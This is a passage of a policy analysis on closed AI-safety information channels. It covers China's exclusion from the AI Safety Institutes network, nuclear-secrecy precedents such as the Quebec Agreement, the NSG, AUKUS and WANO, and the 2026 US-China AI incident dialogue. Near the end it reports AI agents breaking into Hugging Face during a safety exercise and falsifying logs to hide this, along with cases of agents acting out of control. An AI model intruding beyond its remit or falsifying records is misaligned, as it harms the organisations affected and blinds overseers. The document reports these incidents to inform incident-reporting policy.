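Analysts in China interpreted the draft as an attempt to isolate their country. Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble* quotes Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" to split the world market. His complaint was about markets and hardware, but a letter telling third countries to avoid a Chinese organisation would be much clearer evidence of an effort to gain an advantage than China's absence from the Network.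 If Beijing has grown more suspicious since August, the closed safety channels may have contributed little.

### What do developing countries want?

Officials from developing countries have mostly asked for technology, skills and a say in the rules. At the Shanghai conference in July, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI and that every state should be able to build its own digital infrastructure. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* reports that his AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, had hoped joining would bring investment, technology transfer and new industries such as chips and batteries, and that he planned courses with Stanford University. Kazakhstan wanted much the same things from both superpowers, and neither man is reported to have mentioned test results.

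The choice of delegates suggests the same thing. Togo sent its minister of digital transformation to sign the WAICO agreement, and Brunei sent its minister of transport and infocommunications. Brazil's representative was Esther Dweck, whose ministry covers public administration and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial de* (2026). A government mainly worried about missing warnings of dangerous models might have sent someone responsible for security. This is only weak evidence, since the organisers' plans for WAICO would have influenced whom each government chose.

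A broader group of governments met in New Delhi in February 2026, at the summit that followed the one in Paris. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) begins with the principle that humanity should share AI's benefits. Its themes include training people and widening access to AI.

China has tailored its offer to these wishes. Yicai reported that when China ratified the agreement, its foreign ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. The 5,000 training places that Xi promised developing countries will be spread over five years, according to Nhân Dân's *Xúc tiến thành lập Tổ chức Hợp tác trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

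Safety findings could still help poorer countries. A hospital in Togo that runs the same software as one in Britain has the same flaws to repair, and its staff would benefit from an early warning even if their government had never asked for one. But these governments have less reason than China to resent the closed channels, because they do not compete with American developers and many lack testers who could use a detailed finding. Kenya gained some testing expertise by taking part in the Network's exercises, so an invitation to join the tests might help these governments more than a copy of the results.

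### Russia

Russia was one of the original WAICO signatories, and its government formally accepted the agreement in November 2026. According to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova had earlier described AI as a further area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Russia also promotes its views on AI through the United Nations, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security group that includes China).

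Neither Vesti nor Klerk reports any Russian complaint about the Network or about withheld safety findings. Russia was already working closely with China and had few Western partners left after its invasion of Ukraine, so it would probably have joined a Chinese-led AI organisation even without the Network.

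## What happened in earlier cases when a closed group shared sensitive information?

Closed channels for sharing AI information are too new to show how excluded states behave over decades, but nuclear technology offers older cases. Britain and the United States agreed to share their work on the atomic bomb in 1943. The main exporters of nuclear equipment began meeting privately in 1975. In 2021 the United States and Britain promised to help Australia build nuclear-powered submarines. By contrast, nuclear power station operators brought both Cold War blocs into one confidential exchange in 1989. Some of these groups shared information about weapons and others about safety, and a rival has less reason to fear an exchange about accidents.

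### The wartime bomb agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943 so that their scientists could build an atomic bomb together. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* gives the text, in which the two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about the project without each other's consent. This was a broad form of originator control that covered a whole subject rather than individual documents.

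*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Gordon Arneson, describes three levels of exchange. Members of a joint Combined Policy Committee and their closest technical advisers could share everything. Scientists could share fully with people in the other country who worked on the same part of the project. The two countries could share knowledge of how to design, build and run the large plants only under special arrangements that the committee had to approve. Nearly all of this exchange was for making a weapon.

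The Soviet Union was an ally but not part of the agreement. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion that they tell the world about the atomic bomb project in order to seek international control. They also wanted enquiries into the physicist Niels Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians", according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*.

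### What Moscow knew

Soviet intelligence had learned of the work long before the Quebec Agreement. In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow the Maud Report, in which a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Readly's *The soviet union had invented the atomic bomb first?* (2024) recounts that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Soviet intelligence, feared a trick, and that the Soviet Union largely ignored the report. The report was accurate, but Beria had no good way to check it.

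The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded, without any help from spies, that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The letter probably would not have been enough by itself, according to a New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's work on Stalin and the bomb. Still, the episode shows that withholding research can reveal that a secret project exists.

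Soviet spies later took information from inside the American project. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) names Oscar Seborer, who passed on details of the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb 49 months after the first American test.

Moscow even had an agent in the committee that ran the exchange. In December 1947 the British diplomat Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy who fled to Moscow in 1951, signed the record of a meeting as one of the committee's joint secretaries (U.S. Department of State, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, 1947). The Soviet Union, the main excluded state, may therefore have known more about the channel than most members of Congress or Parliament did. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1954 that he could not have revealed the Quebec Agreement to Parliament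 (Hansard, 1954).

The effect of exclusion on Soviet suspicion is much harder to determine. Stalin had reason to want a bomb simply because the Americans had one and had used it. Briefing him in 1944 would not have removed that reason, though it might have spared him the insult of learning about the project from spies. The arms race that followed is therefore poor evidence of what exclusion alone can cause.

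### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an account of the atomic bomb project. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written it at the request of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of the bomb. *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025) reports that a commercial edition followed in September and became a bestseller.

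Some critics at the time thought Groves had protected the wrong things. They argued that the overall picture could serve as a road map, and that anyone who tried to follow it would work out the details. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, discusses this objection on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Publishing AI test results now raises a similar worry.

The Soviets quickly translated the report and noticed changes between editions. The Army's first printing, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence about reactor "poisoning", in which by-products of the nuclear reaction build up and interfere with it. Someone removed that sentence from the commercial edition. The Russian translators worked mainly from the commercial edition but included the missing sentence word for word, according to a passage reposted on LiveJournal. The deletion may have shown careful readers that the sentence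 mattered.

That sentence was also the closest thing in the report to a safety finding, since it described how a reactor could go wrong. The same description was useful to weapons makers because the reactors at Hanford made plutonium for bombs. Groves considered the sentence a borderline secret.

### The allies fall out

The exchange between the allies almost collapsed after the war. On 16 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation". The British thought this entitled them to assistance in building their own plutonium plants. According to Arneson, Truman replied that the words covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

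American officials also feared that a new sharing agreement would harm United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy, because the UN Charter might have required the allies to register the agreement publicly. ICAAD's *Disarmament Negotiations* records that the Soviet Union had agreed in December 1945 to co-sponsor those talks.

Congress then shut Britain out by law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made no exception for Britain, which had produced the Maud Report. It forbade any exchange of information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category of "restricted data", which covered bomb making, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment.

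Secrecy probably contributed to this result. The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement when it passed the Act. According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on exq.pages.dev, the senator who sponsored the Act later told Churchill that it would not have existed if he and his colleagues had known about the agreement. This is a second-hand report of a remark made to please a guest, but other records show similar confusion. According to the U.S. Department of State, American officials had no authenticated copy of what Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944, and after Roosevelt died they asked the British for a photocopy.

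### Safety as a way back

When the allies resumed talks in December 1947, David Lilienthal, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave "procedures for radiological safety" as an example of something they could exchange. In January 1948, the allies agreed on nine areas of cooperation, including the detection of distant nuclear explosions and the design of a type of reactor.

The deal was not mainly about safety. Robert Lovett told a congressional committee in 1948 that the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). The United States would also get all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years and much of Britain's stockpile. The deal also ended its wartime promise to seek British consent before using the bomb.

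The technical visits produced intelligence too. American scientists returning from England in the summer of 1948 reported that Britain's plutonium programme appeared to be aimed at weapons. The commission asked to discuss what this meant for future cooperation, according to the U.S. Department of State. If allies could learn this much about each other through a civil exchange, Soviet officials had some grounds to doubt that such exchanges were only about safety.

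The members knew that the channel might look bad. The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) records that the Canadian ambassador, Hume Wrong, feared that a joint announcement would be "a severe shock to certain friendly powers". He proposed that officials mention the cooperation unobtrusively in speeches and avoid the term "Declassification Guide", which might suggest that they were holding much more back. Lilienthal duly mentioned the exchange while opening an exhibition in New York. The press learned that the exchange did not include weapons, according to Papers Past's *Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets*.

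The American monopoly on the bomb ended in 1949, but the partnership between the United States and Britain recovered. A 1954 law, reproduced by CounselStack, let the United States cooperate with other countries on health and safety while barring the transfer of weapon designs. In 1958 the United States and Britain resumed working together on weapons.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium made with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that the American safeguards had been "lousy". His advisers proposed either a large, well-publicised conference or a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and Kissinger preferred the smaller meeting. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National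 Security Archive, 2014) describes these events using American records.

Seven nuclear exporters met in London in April 1975: Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The group therefore included the Americans' main rival from the start. The Americans assumed the Soviet Union belonged there because it had co-sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and might become a major exporter. They wondered how Soviet officials would feel as the only Communists in the room, and planned to assure them that Soviet allies could join later. Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976.

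France was harder to persuade. French officials did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or to look as if they were ganging up on countries outside the treaty. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet confidentially. Confidentiality was therefore one of the terms on which France joined, and it later offended outsiders.

The members agreed on common rules for exports and consulted each other about sensitive sales. They did not share weapon designs or safety findings. The rules they settled in November 1975 required a buyer to protect its installations, accept international inspection of anything on a "trigger list" and promise not to make nuclear explosives. A country planning a reactor might find that seven governments had discussed its purchase without it.

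Developing countries began to speak of a "secret cartel", and the members responded by becoming slightly less secretive. In September 1977 they agreed to give the guidelines to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which published them in February 1978. The State Department had hesitated because the text showed how little the members had agreed on. It still did not require buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, a rule Washington now wanted.

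Publication did not end the resentment. According to the National Security Archive, the charge that the group was a cartel remained a significant objection for years. Outsiders could now read the rules, but they still had no part in writing them and could not hear the discussions of individual sales. The group later had the IAEA publish a paper on its origins and activities, which the group updates periodically, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* In 2023 Reitmann, an analyst in Vienna, still argued for more openness in *Reforming the 'London Club'*.

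The members stopped meeting in 1978 because they disagreed about the next steps, and resumed only after the Gulf War, when they learned how far Iraq's nuclear programme had got. The published guidelines stayed in use throughout, but they had gaps. In 1978–79 British officials found that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy uranium enrichment equipment that the trigger list did not cover.

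The group now has 48 members, including China, according to Unbound Medicine's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, a copy of a US government reference entry. An outsider can therefore join without the group dissolving. India is still not a member, although the members have granted it an exception to their rules.

### AUKUS at the nuclear agency

On 15 September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Britain and the United States would help Australia build at least eight nuclear-powered submarines. The cooperation is military and involves knowledge of naval reactors and their fuel. China learned of the plan from a public announcement and had no part in the technical exchange.

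China raised its objection to AUKUS at the IAEA, whose safeguards check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards are separate from accident prevention. In November 2021 the agency's board gave AUKUS its own agenda item, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) called "very unusual and extraordinary". According to Park's *China Opposes AUKUS Nuclear Submarine Cooperation*, China's envoy, Wang Qun, asked for a special committee open to the agency's members and wanted the three AUKUS countries to stop cooperating until the committee reached consensus.

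In a position paper in September 2022, China called the partnership "an act of nuclear proliferation". MalaysiaNow (2022) reports that Australia replied that it could not and would not use the submarines' fuel to make weapons. No party to the NPT had nuclear-powered submarines except the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, so China was raising a real question about the treaty. China also had an obvious strategic interest in keeping Australia from getting the submarines.

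That month the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, sent member states a confidential report on the matter. He welcomed the partners' engagement with the agency, according to Overt Defense's *China Protests IAEA's Favorable Review of AUKUS Alliance* (2022). China could read the report as a member, but was not reassured. Wang called it "absurd" and accused Grossi of exceeding his authority, according to South China Morning Post's *China protests International Atomic Energy Agency over Aukus*.

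China then contested the details. The Statesman reported that China's Permanent Mission in Vienna claimed to have blocked an amendment on AUKUS at the IAEA's General Conference. Shine's *China opposes IAEA using budget for AUKUS-related safeguards activities* reports that China objected in November to spending the agency's budget on this work. A year later, its envoy was still asking for talks between governments, and in April 2025 the mission held a workshop in Vienna to press for them. The mission's *Chair's Summary* (2025) went to the agency's board for its June meeting.

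The demand for a wider process has critics. Mayhew, in *Naval nuclear propulsion and IAEA safeguards*, expects a new special committee to run into the same problems as an earlier one, and notes that an arrangement suited to Australia might be quite wrong for another country.

China's campaign against AUKUS is a useful standard for judging its remarks about AI. Beijing objected to AUKUS for more than three years, and it named the channel, the material, the rule it thought the partners were breaking and the remedy it wanted. It has made no comparable complaint about the Network or about withheld safety findings. This may be because these channels trouble Beijing less than military ones do, but AI also has no established agency where China could put such a complaint on the agenda.

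The objections have not stopped AUKUS, but the partners have had to spend time arguing over them in Vienna. The submarines are still years away, so it is too early to say whether AUKUS will bring the expected gains.

### The nuclear operators after Chernobyl

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) kept its information confidential but admitted operators from both sides of the Cold War. Before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the nuclear world was "split along Cold War lines", a WANO official said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. The accident persuaded operators that a disaster at one plant harmed them all, and they met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to sign WANO's charter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) counted 150 operating authorities from 31 countries.

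The nuclear operators who founded WANO planned to speed up the exchange of information on reactor design and operation, build a shared database and put the staff of different power stations in direct contact. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* notes that many of the programmes followed those of an American institute that the industry had set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. WANO opened regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a coordinating office in London, so neither the Western nor the Soviet bloc had to send its reports to the other's capital.

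Peer review became the main way to share experience. A team of experts from other plants visits a power station, watches how the staff run it and tells the operator what to improve. The operator can be frank because the findings are confidential. WANO later added an assessment that gives each chief executive a number showing how the company ranks. The number would be embarrassing if published, but it gives a manager a strong private reason to act.

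WANO carried out its first review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary, according to its *Our history*. By 2003 it had completed its 200th, at the South Ukraine plant, according to its members' magazine (WANO, 2003). WANO's *Safety is everyone's business* reports that the association now has more than 120 members, which operate over 430 reactors.

The dates weaken WANO as an example of cooperation between enemies. The operators signed the charter when relations between the blocs were already improving, and the Soviet Union no longer existed by the time of the review at Paks. WANO is evidence that operators from both blocs could agree to such an exchange late in the Cold War, but not that they could have run one in 1962.

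Most accounts of the success of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) come from WANO itself or the nuclear industry. Japan's nuclear operators were members when the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, so membership did not guarantee safety. WANO's reviews may have prevented other accidents, but there is no way to tell how many from its own history.

The people left out of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) were the public, whom plant operators may not have told about faults at a nearby reactor. That is a real harm of confidentiality, but it is different from making a rival government suspicious.

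### What four cases can establish

| Case | What members shared | Main outsiders | What outsiders knew | Reaction | What became of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-American exchange | Weapons information; later some on safety and reactors | Soviet Union; after 1946, in part, Britain | Moscow knew a great deal through spies | Moscow built a bomb; London protested and built its own | The monopoly lasted four years; the partnership recovered |
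| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Export rules and views on sensitive sales | Mostly developing countries | Little until 1978, then the rules but not the discussions | Complaints of a cartel | The rules survived and membership grew |
| AUKUS | Military reactor technology | China, among others | The plan, but not the technology | A long campaign at the IAEA | Too early to tell |
| WANO | Safety information | The public | That reviews took place, but few results | No comparable objection from a rival state | The exchange has lasted since 1989 |

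Four cases can show what is possible, and so can refute a sweeping claim. WANO shows that a confidential exchange does not have to exclude the other bloc. AUKUS shows that a report from an international agency does not always calm an excluded state. The suppliers' experience shows that members can publish their rules and still be accused of running a cartel.

These cases cannot show how often exclusion causes suspicion. They are famous partly because someone complained or because governments later opened their files. A closed channel that annoyed nobody would have left fewer traces, so the well-known cases probably make such channels look more troublesome than they are.

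It is also hard to tell whether the subject or the membership mattered more to how rivals reacted. The two groups that faced a hostile great power shared military technology and excluded that power, while WANO shared safety information and included the rival. China might object to AUKUS just as strongly if the partners invited it to observe, and Soviet operators might have ignored a Western safety group that excluded them.

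The most useful precedent for AI would be a case where allies shared only safety information and their rival was left out. The 1948 exchange on radiological safety comes closest, but it was part of a larger deal over uranium and reactors. The committee's minutes don't record how Moscow reacted, and any Soviet irritation would be hard to separate from tension over the Berlin blockade, which had begun that June.

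### Where the comparison with AI fails

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the American government owned all fissionable material in the country and almost all the plants that could make it. Frontier AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies, which may know about a fault months before any official does. The government can order these companies to withhold a model, but it cannot share findings it hasn't been told about.

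WANO is a closer match in this respect, because its members are the companies and agencies that run the plants. But they had less to lose by helping each other. A Hungarian power station did not lose customers when a Japanese one became safer, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek sell to many of the same people. An AI developer that described its worst failure to competitors could give away a commercial secret.

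Nuclear secrets also took a long time to use. A government that stole a bomb design still needed uranium, reactors and thousands of workers, which is partly why the United States bargained hard over Britain's uranium stockpile in 1948. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could slow the spread of weapons because equipment such as centrifuges has to be shipped across borders. A jailbreak can be emailed and tried the same day. The group's methods therefore suit controls on advanced chips, which are also physical goods, better than controls on safety findings.

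The 1954 law could separate health and safety from weapon design because the two were usually different bodies of knowledge. A report that operators at Paks had misread an alarm would not have helped anyone build a warhead. The sentence about reactor poisoning shows that nuclear knowledge could sometimes serve both purposes, but that was a borderline case. In AI cybersecurity such overlap is common, and the logs of simulated cyberattacks are an example. A WANO for AI could exchange accounts of accidents and advice on running tests fairly easily, but its members would still have to decide what to do with the logs.

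## Can allies inform a rival without admitting it to the channel?

The members of a closed channel could tell China some of what they know without letting it in. They could publish the channel's purpose, share harmless material, warn of particular dangers, invite Chinese scientists to part of the work, or leave discussions to experts outside government. The American government has begun to discuss AI risks with China directly, in the same months that it signed new agreements with its allies.

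### Five options compared

| Option | What the members would reveal | What it would cost them | What China could learn about their aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the channel's existence, membership and scope | Who takes part and which subjects they discuss | Little, apart from awkward questions about the rest | Little, since a group seeking an advantage could publish the same page |
| Passing on low-risk material, such as testing standards | How they think a test should work | Staff time, and perhaps slightly better Chinese models | A little, if the material is useful and not already public |
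| Warning of incidents | That something went wrong, and perhaps which system failed | Embarrassment, and sometimes the loss of a weakness they could have exploited | A good deal, when the warning costs the sender something |
| Observer status or joint tests | How their testers work from day to day | Security checks, legal problems and more guarded talk between members | A good deal about the meetings China attends, but nothing about the others |
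| Expert dialogues | What well-connected outsiders believe | Very little | How the other side thinks, but not what its agencies know |

The formula for how exclusion changes a state's beliefs also applies to these gestures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the members seek an advantage. If 95% of safety-minded groups would publish a membership list, but so would 80% of groups seeking an advantage, the list should lower Beijing's estimate only to 36%. If the members instead warn Beijing of a flaw they could have exploited, and 60% of safety-minded groups would do this but only 10% of the others, the estimate should fall from 40% to 10%. A gesture that gives up little reassures Beijing less because groups seeking an advantage would be almost as likely to make it.

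Publication could still correct some mistakes. The Network already publishes its membership and mission. Britain and Canada could explain what they mean by "sensitive", or how many reports they exchange in a year, without revealing any findings. An analyst in Beijing who had imagined a trade in hacking tools would then have another account to consider. But outsiders continued to call the nuclear exporters a cartel after they published their rules in 1978.

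Testing standards belong in the lowest of Thurnherr's tiers, and the Network has published some of its guidance. China can download that guidance, so sending it achieves little. Allies might achieve more by answering China's questions about it, for instance when a Chinese institute and AISI get different scores from the same public test.

Experts can discuss subjects that officials are not ready for, and either government can disown what they say. The talks between Brookings and CISS, the Tsinghua centre, continued through more than two years without an official AI dialogue. But the participants do not have the agencies' secret test results and cannot promise that a government will act. Some go-betweens hold office. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested in an interview with Yuyuantantian, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, that his state could build trust with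 China before the federal government did. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints the account's post. A state government could exchange views on regulation, but it does not control classified findings.

### China in a tiered Network

Just before the Network's launch, three researchers connected with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, proposed a way to include China in part of the work. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested three ranks of membership:

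- core members, with an established institute, would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares;
- associate members would join working groups and see selected material, but have no vote;
- observers, such as universities, companies and other governments, would contribute to particular projects.

China could become an associate, or the members could leave out its government and invite individual Chinese institutions as observers. Associate status was mainly for countries whose safety work was just beginning, but Adan and colleagues thought it could also suit a country that core members distrusted. They compared this to the Bletchley summit, where the British hosts invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others.

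They also named the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology as possible observers. The lab had built a widely used testing platform and a set of tests that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The academy tests models too, but it is part of a ministry, so inviting it would be closer to inviting the government.

The proposal's most practical idea is to begin with short projects. A working group could spend six months on one test and then dissolve. If it went badly, the members would have lost little and would know better whether to invite the Chinese side again. An open-weight model would be a suitable subject because nobody would have to grant access.

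A joint test could still run into two problems. The first is that Chinese testers might learn the methods their British counterparts use to draw out a model's hacking abilities. Adan and colleagues list these methods among the things an institute might prefer to withhold. The members could avoid this by using public benchmarks, as they mostly did for the agent exercise. The second problem is the American trade blacklist, but the members could invite an institution that is not on it.

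Ranks might also offend the people they are meant to include. Adan and colleagues warn that a country may be given a lower formal position than it expects. China describes itself as one of "two major AI powers", and might resent having no vote while Singapore had one. It might accept a place for its scientists more easily than a junior place for its government. The proposal would leave the most secret work where it is, on the grounds that methods for testing national security risks may be best kept among countries with intelligence ties.

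The Network does not appear to have adopted the ranks, and it still had its original ten members in July 2026.

### What rivals could study together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, addresses the related question of which research rivals could safely do together. They considered whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. Two areas looked suitable: verification mechanisms (ways to check another party's claims about its AI systems) and shared protocols (common procedures for handling AI safely).

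Suppose a Chinese developer claims to have run a certain safety test on a newly released model. A verification method might let American officials confirm this without seeing the model's weights. Both governments would rely on the method, so each has a reason to look for faults in it. But either might find a fault and keep quiet, which is an argument for publishing the design so that others can examine it.

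By the same standards, a joint study of how well models can hack is riskier, because the testers would have to show each other their elicitation methods. "Testing practices" can therefore mean harmless details, such as how many times to repeat a test, or elicitation methods that most institutes would share only with their closest partners.

### The agreement of September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May. On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according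 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The dialogue therefore began among economic officials, as part of talks about tariffs. This gave it regularly scheduled meetings and a senior official on each side, but it also meant that a trade dispute could delay work on safety.

Both governments announced the results at the end of Xi's state visit that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost the same. Each side promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, a term neither text defines. The Chinese text puts the next exchange "in" November and the American one "by" November. The White House wrote "super intelligence" throughout, and China wrote "AI".

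A recent near miss may have made the idea seem more urgent. Two days before the New York meeting, CNN reported that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. Its output wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the analysis. This account comes second-hand from a Chinese blogger's commentary, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang, 2026). The commentary adds that neither government has linked the episode to the agreement.

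An incident channel might not have prevented the boarding, because the Americans did not yet know the machine had made a mistake. It would have been most useful afterwards, when they had to persuade Beijing that the boarding was an error.

The two governments were also repairing older lines of communication. In September they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their defence departments met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss preventing crises, and their militaries discussed safety at sea in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. So the AI channel could draw on people who already knew each other.

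### When to call, and whom

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asking whether an incident would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. American experts interviewed by VOA gave different answers about what should prompt a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

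AISI's accident in July shows how much the choice matters. If one of the organisations its agents acted against had been Chinese, a rule like Triolo's would probably have required Britain to call Beijing, whereas under Chan's higher threshold it might have had nothing to report.

A low threshold could produce too many alerts. Wang cites a count by CLTR, a British organisation, of 306 cases of AI systems out of control in July alone, or almost ten a day. Officials who received ten alerts a day would soon stop reading them closely. A high threshold would produce fewer alerts, but the other side would then learn very little from silence. The two governments could exchange monthly summaries of small incidents and call each other immediately about large ones.

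Yuyuantantian's post offers some evidence of what China wanted to settle. It proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens when one side fails to report. A government interested only in publicity would have had little need to raise these questions. The post is not an official negotiating position, though it says that someone on the Chinese side of the talks had described the plan to take up specific issues in November.

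Neither government can pass on an incident it has not heard about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Even an honest company may be slow to notice an incident if its AI agents try to conceal it. When nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, they tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

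A hotline also needs people who have permission to answer it. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times. Triolo suggested that technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes, answer the line, while Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the two leaders. If CAISI and its Chinese counterpart staffed the line, their testers would have regular contact without China joining the Network.

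### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

This is broadly what the Network's members do with each other. If the exchange took place, China would get directly from Washington some of what it missed by being outside the Network. Bessent was describing an expectation, and he did not say which practices he meant. Chinese institutes would presumably have to offer something too, so American officials could also learn how China tests its models.

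According to VOA, citing Reuters, the emergency mechanism Bessent and He had discussed had "yet to become operational" a week later, and the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

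Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which is more definite than the Chinese account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Bessent thought American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

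The main evidence for that agreement is Bessent's account. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions it. The Chinese embassy in Washington did say that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with the agreement, but it did not specifically mention weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check.

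Trump told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on reasonable rules, as The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports, but he told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Neither leader is reported to have announced that the incident channel had opened or that testers had begun to exchange methods.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed a more ambitious subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin. There appears to be no public account of what the session decided. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

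### The warning centre that never opened

Governments have agreed on better-planned channels than this one and then failed to open them. In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers there would have shared early-warning data on missile launches so that neither side mistook a harmless launch for an attack.

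In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and feared it was an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators.

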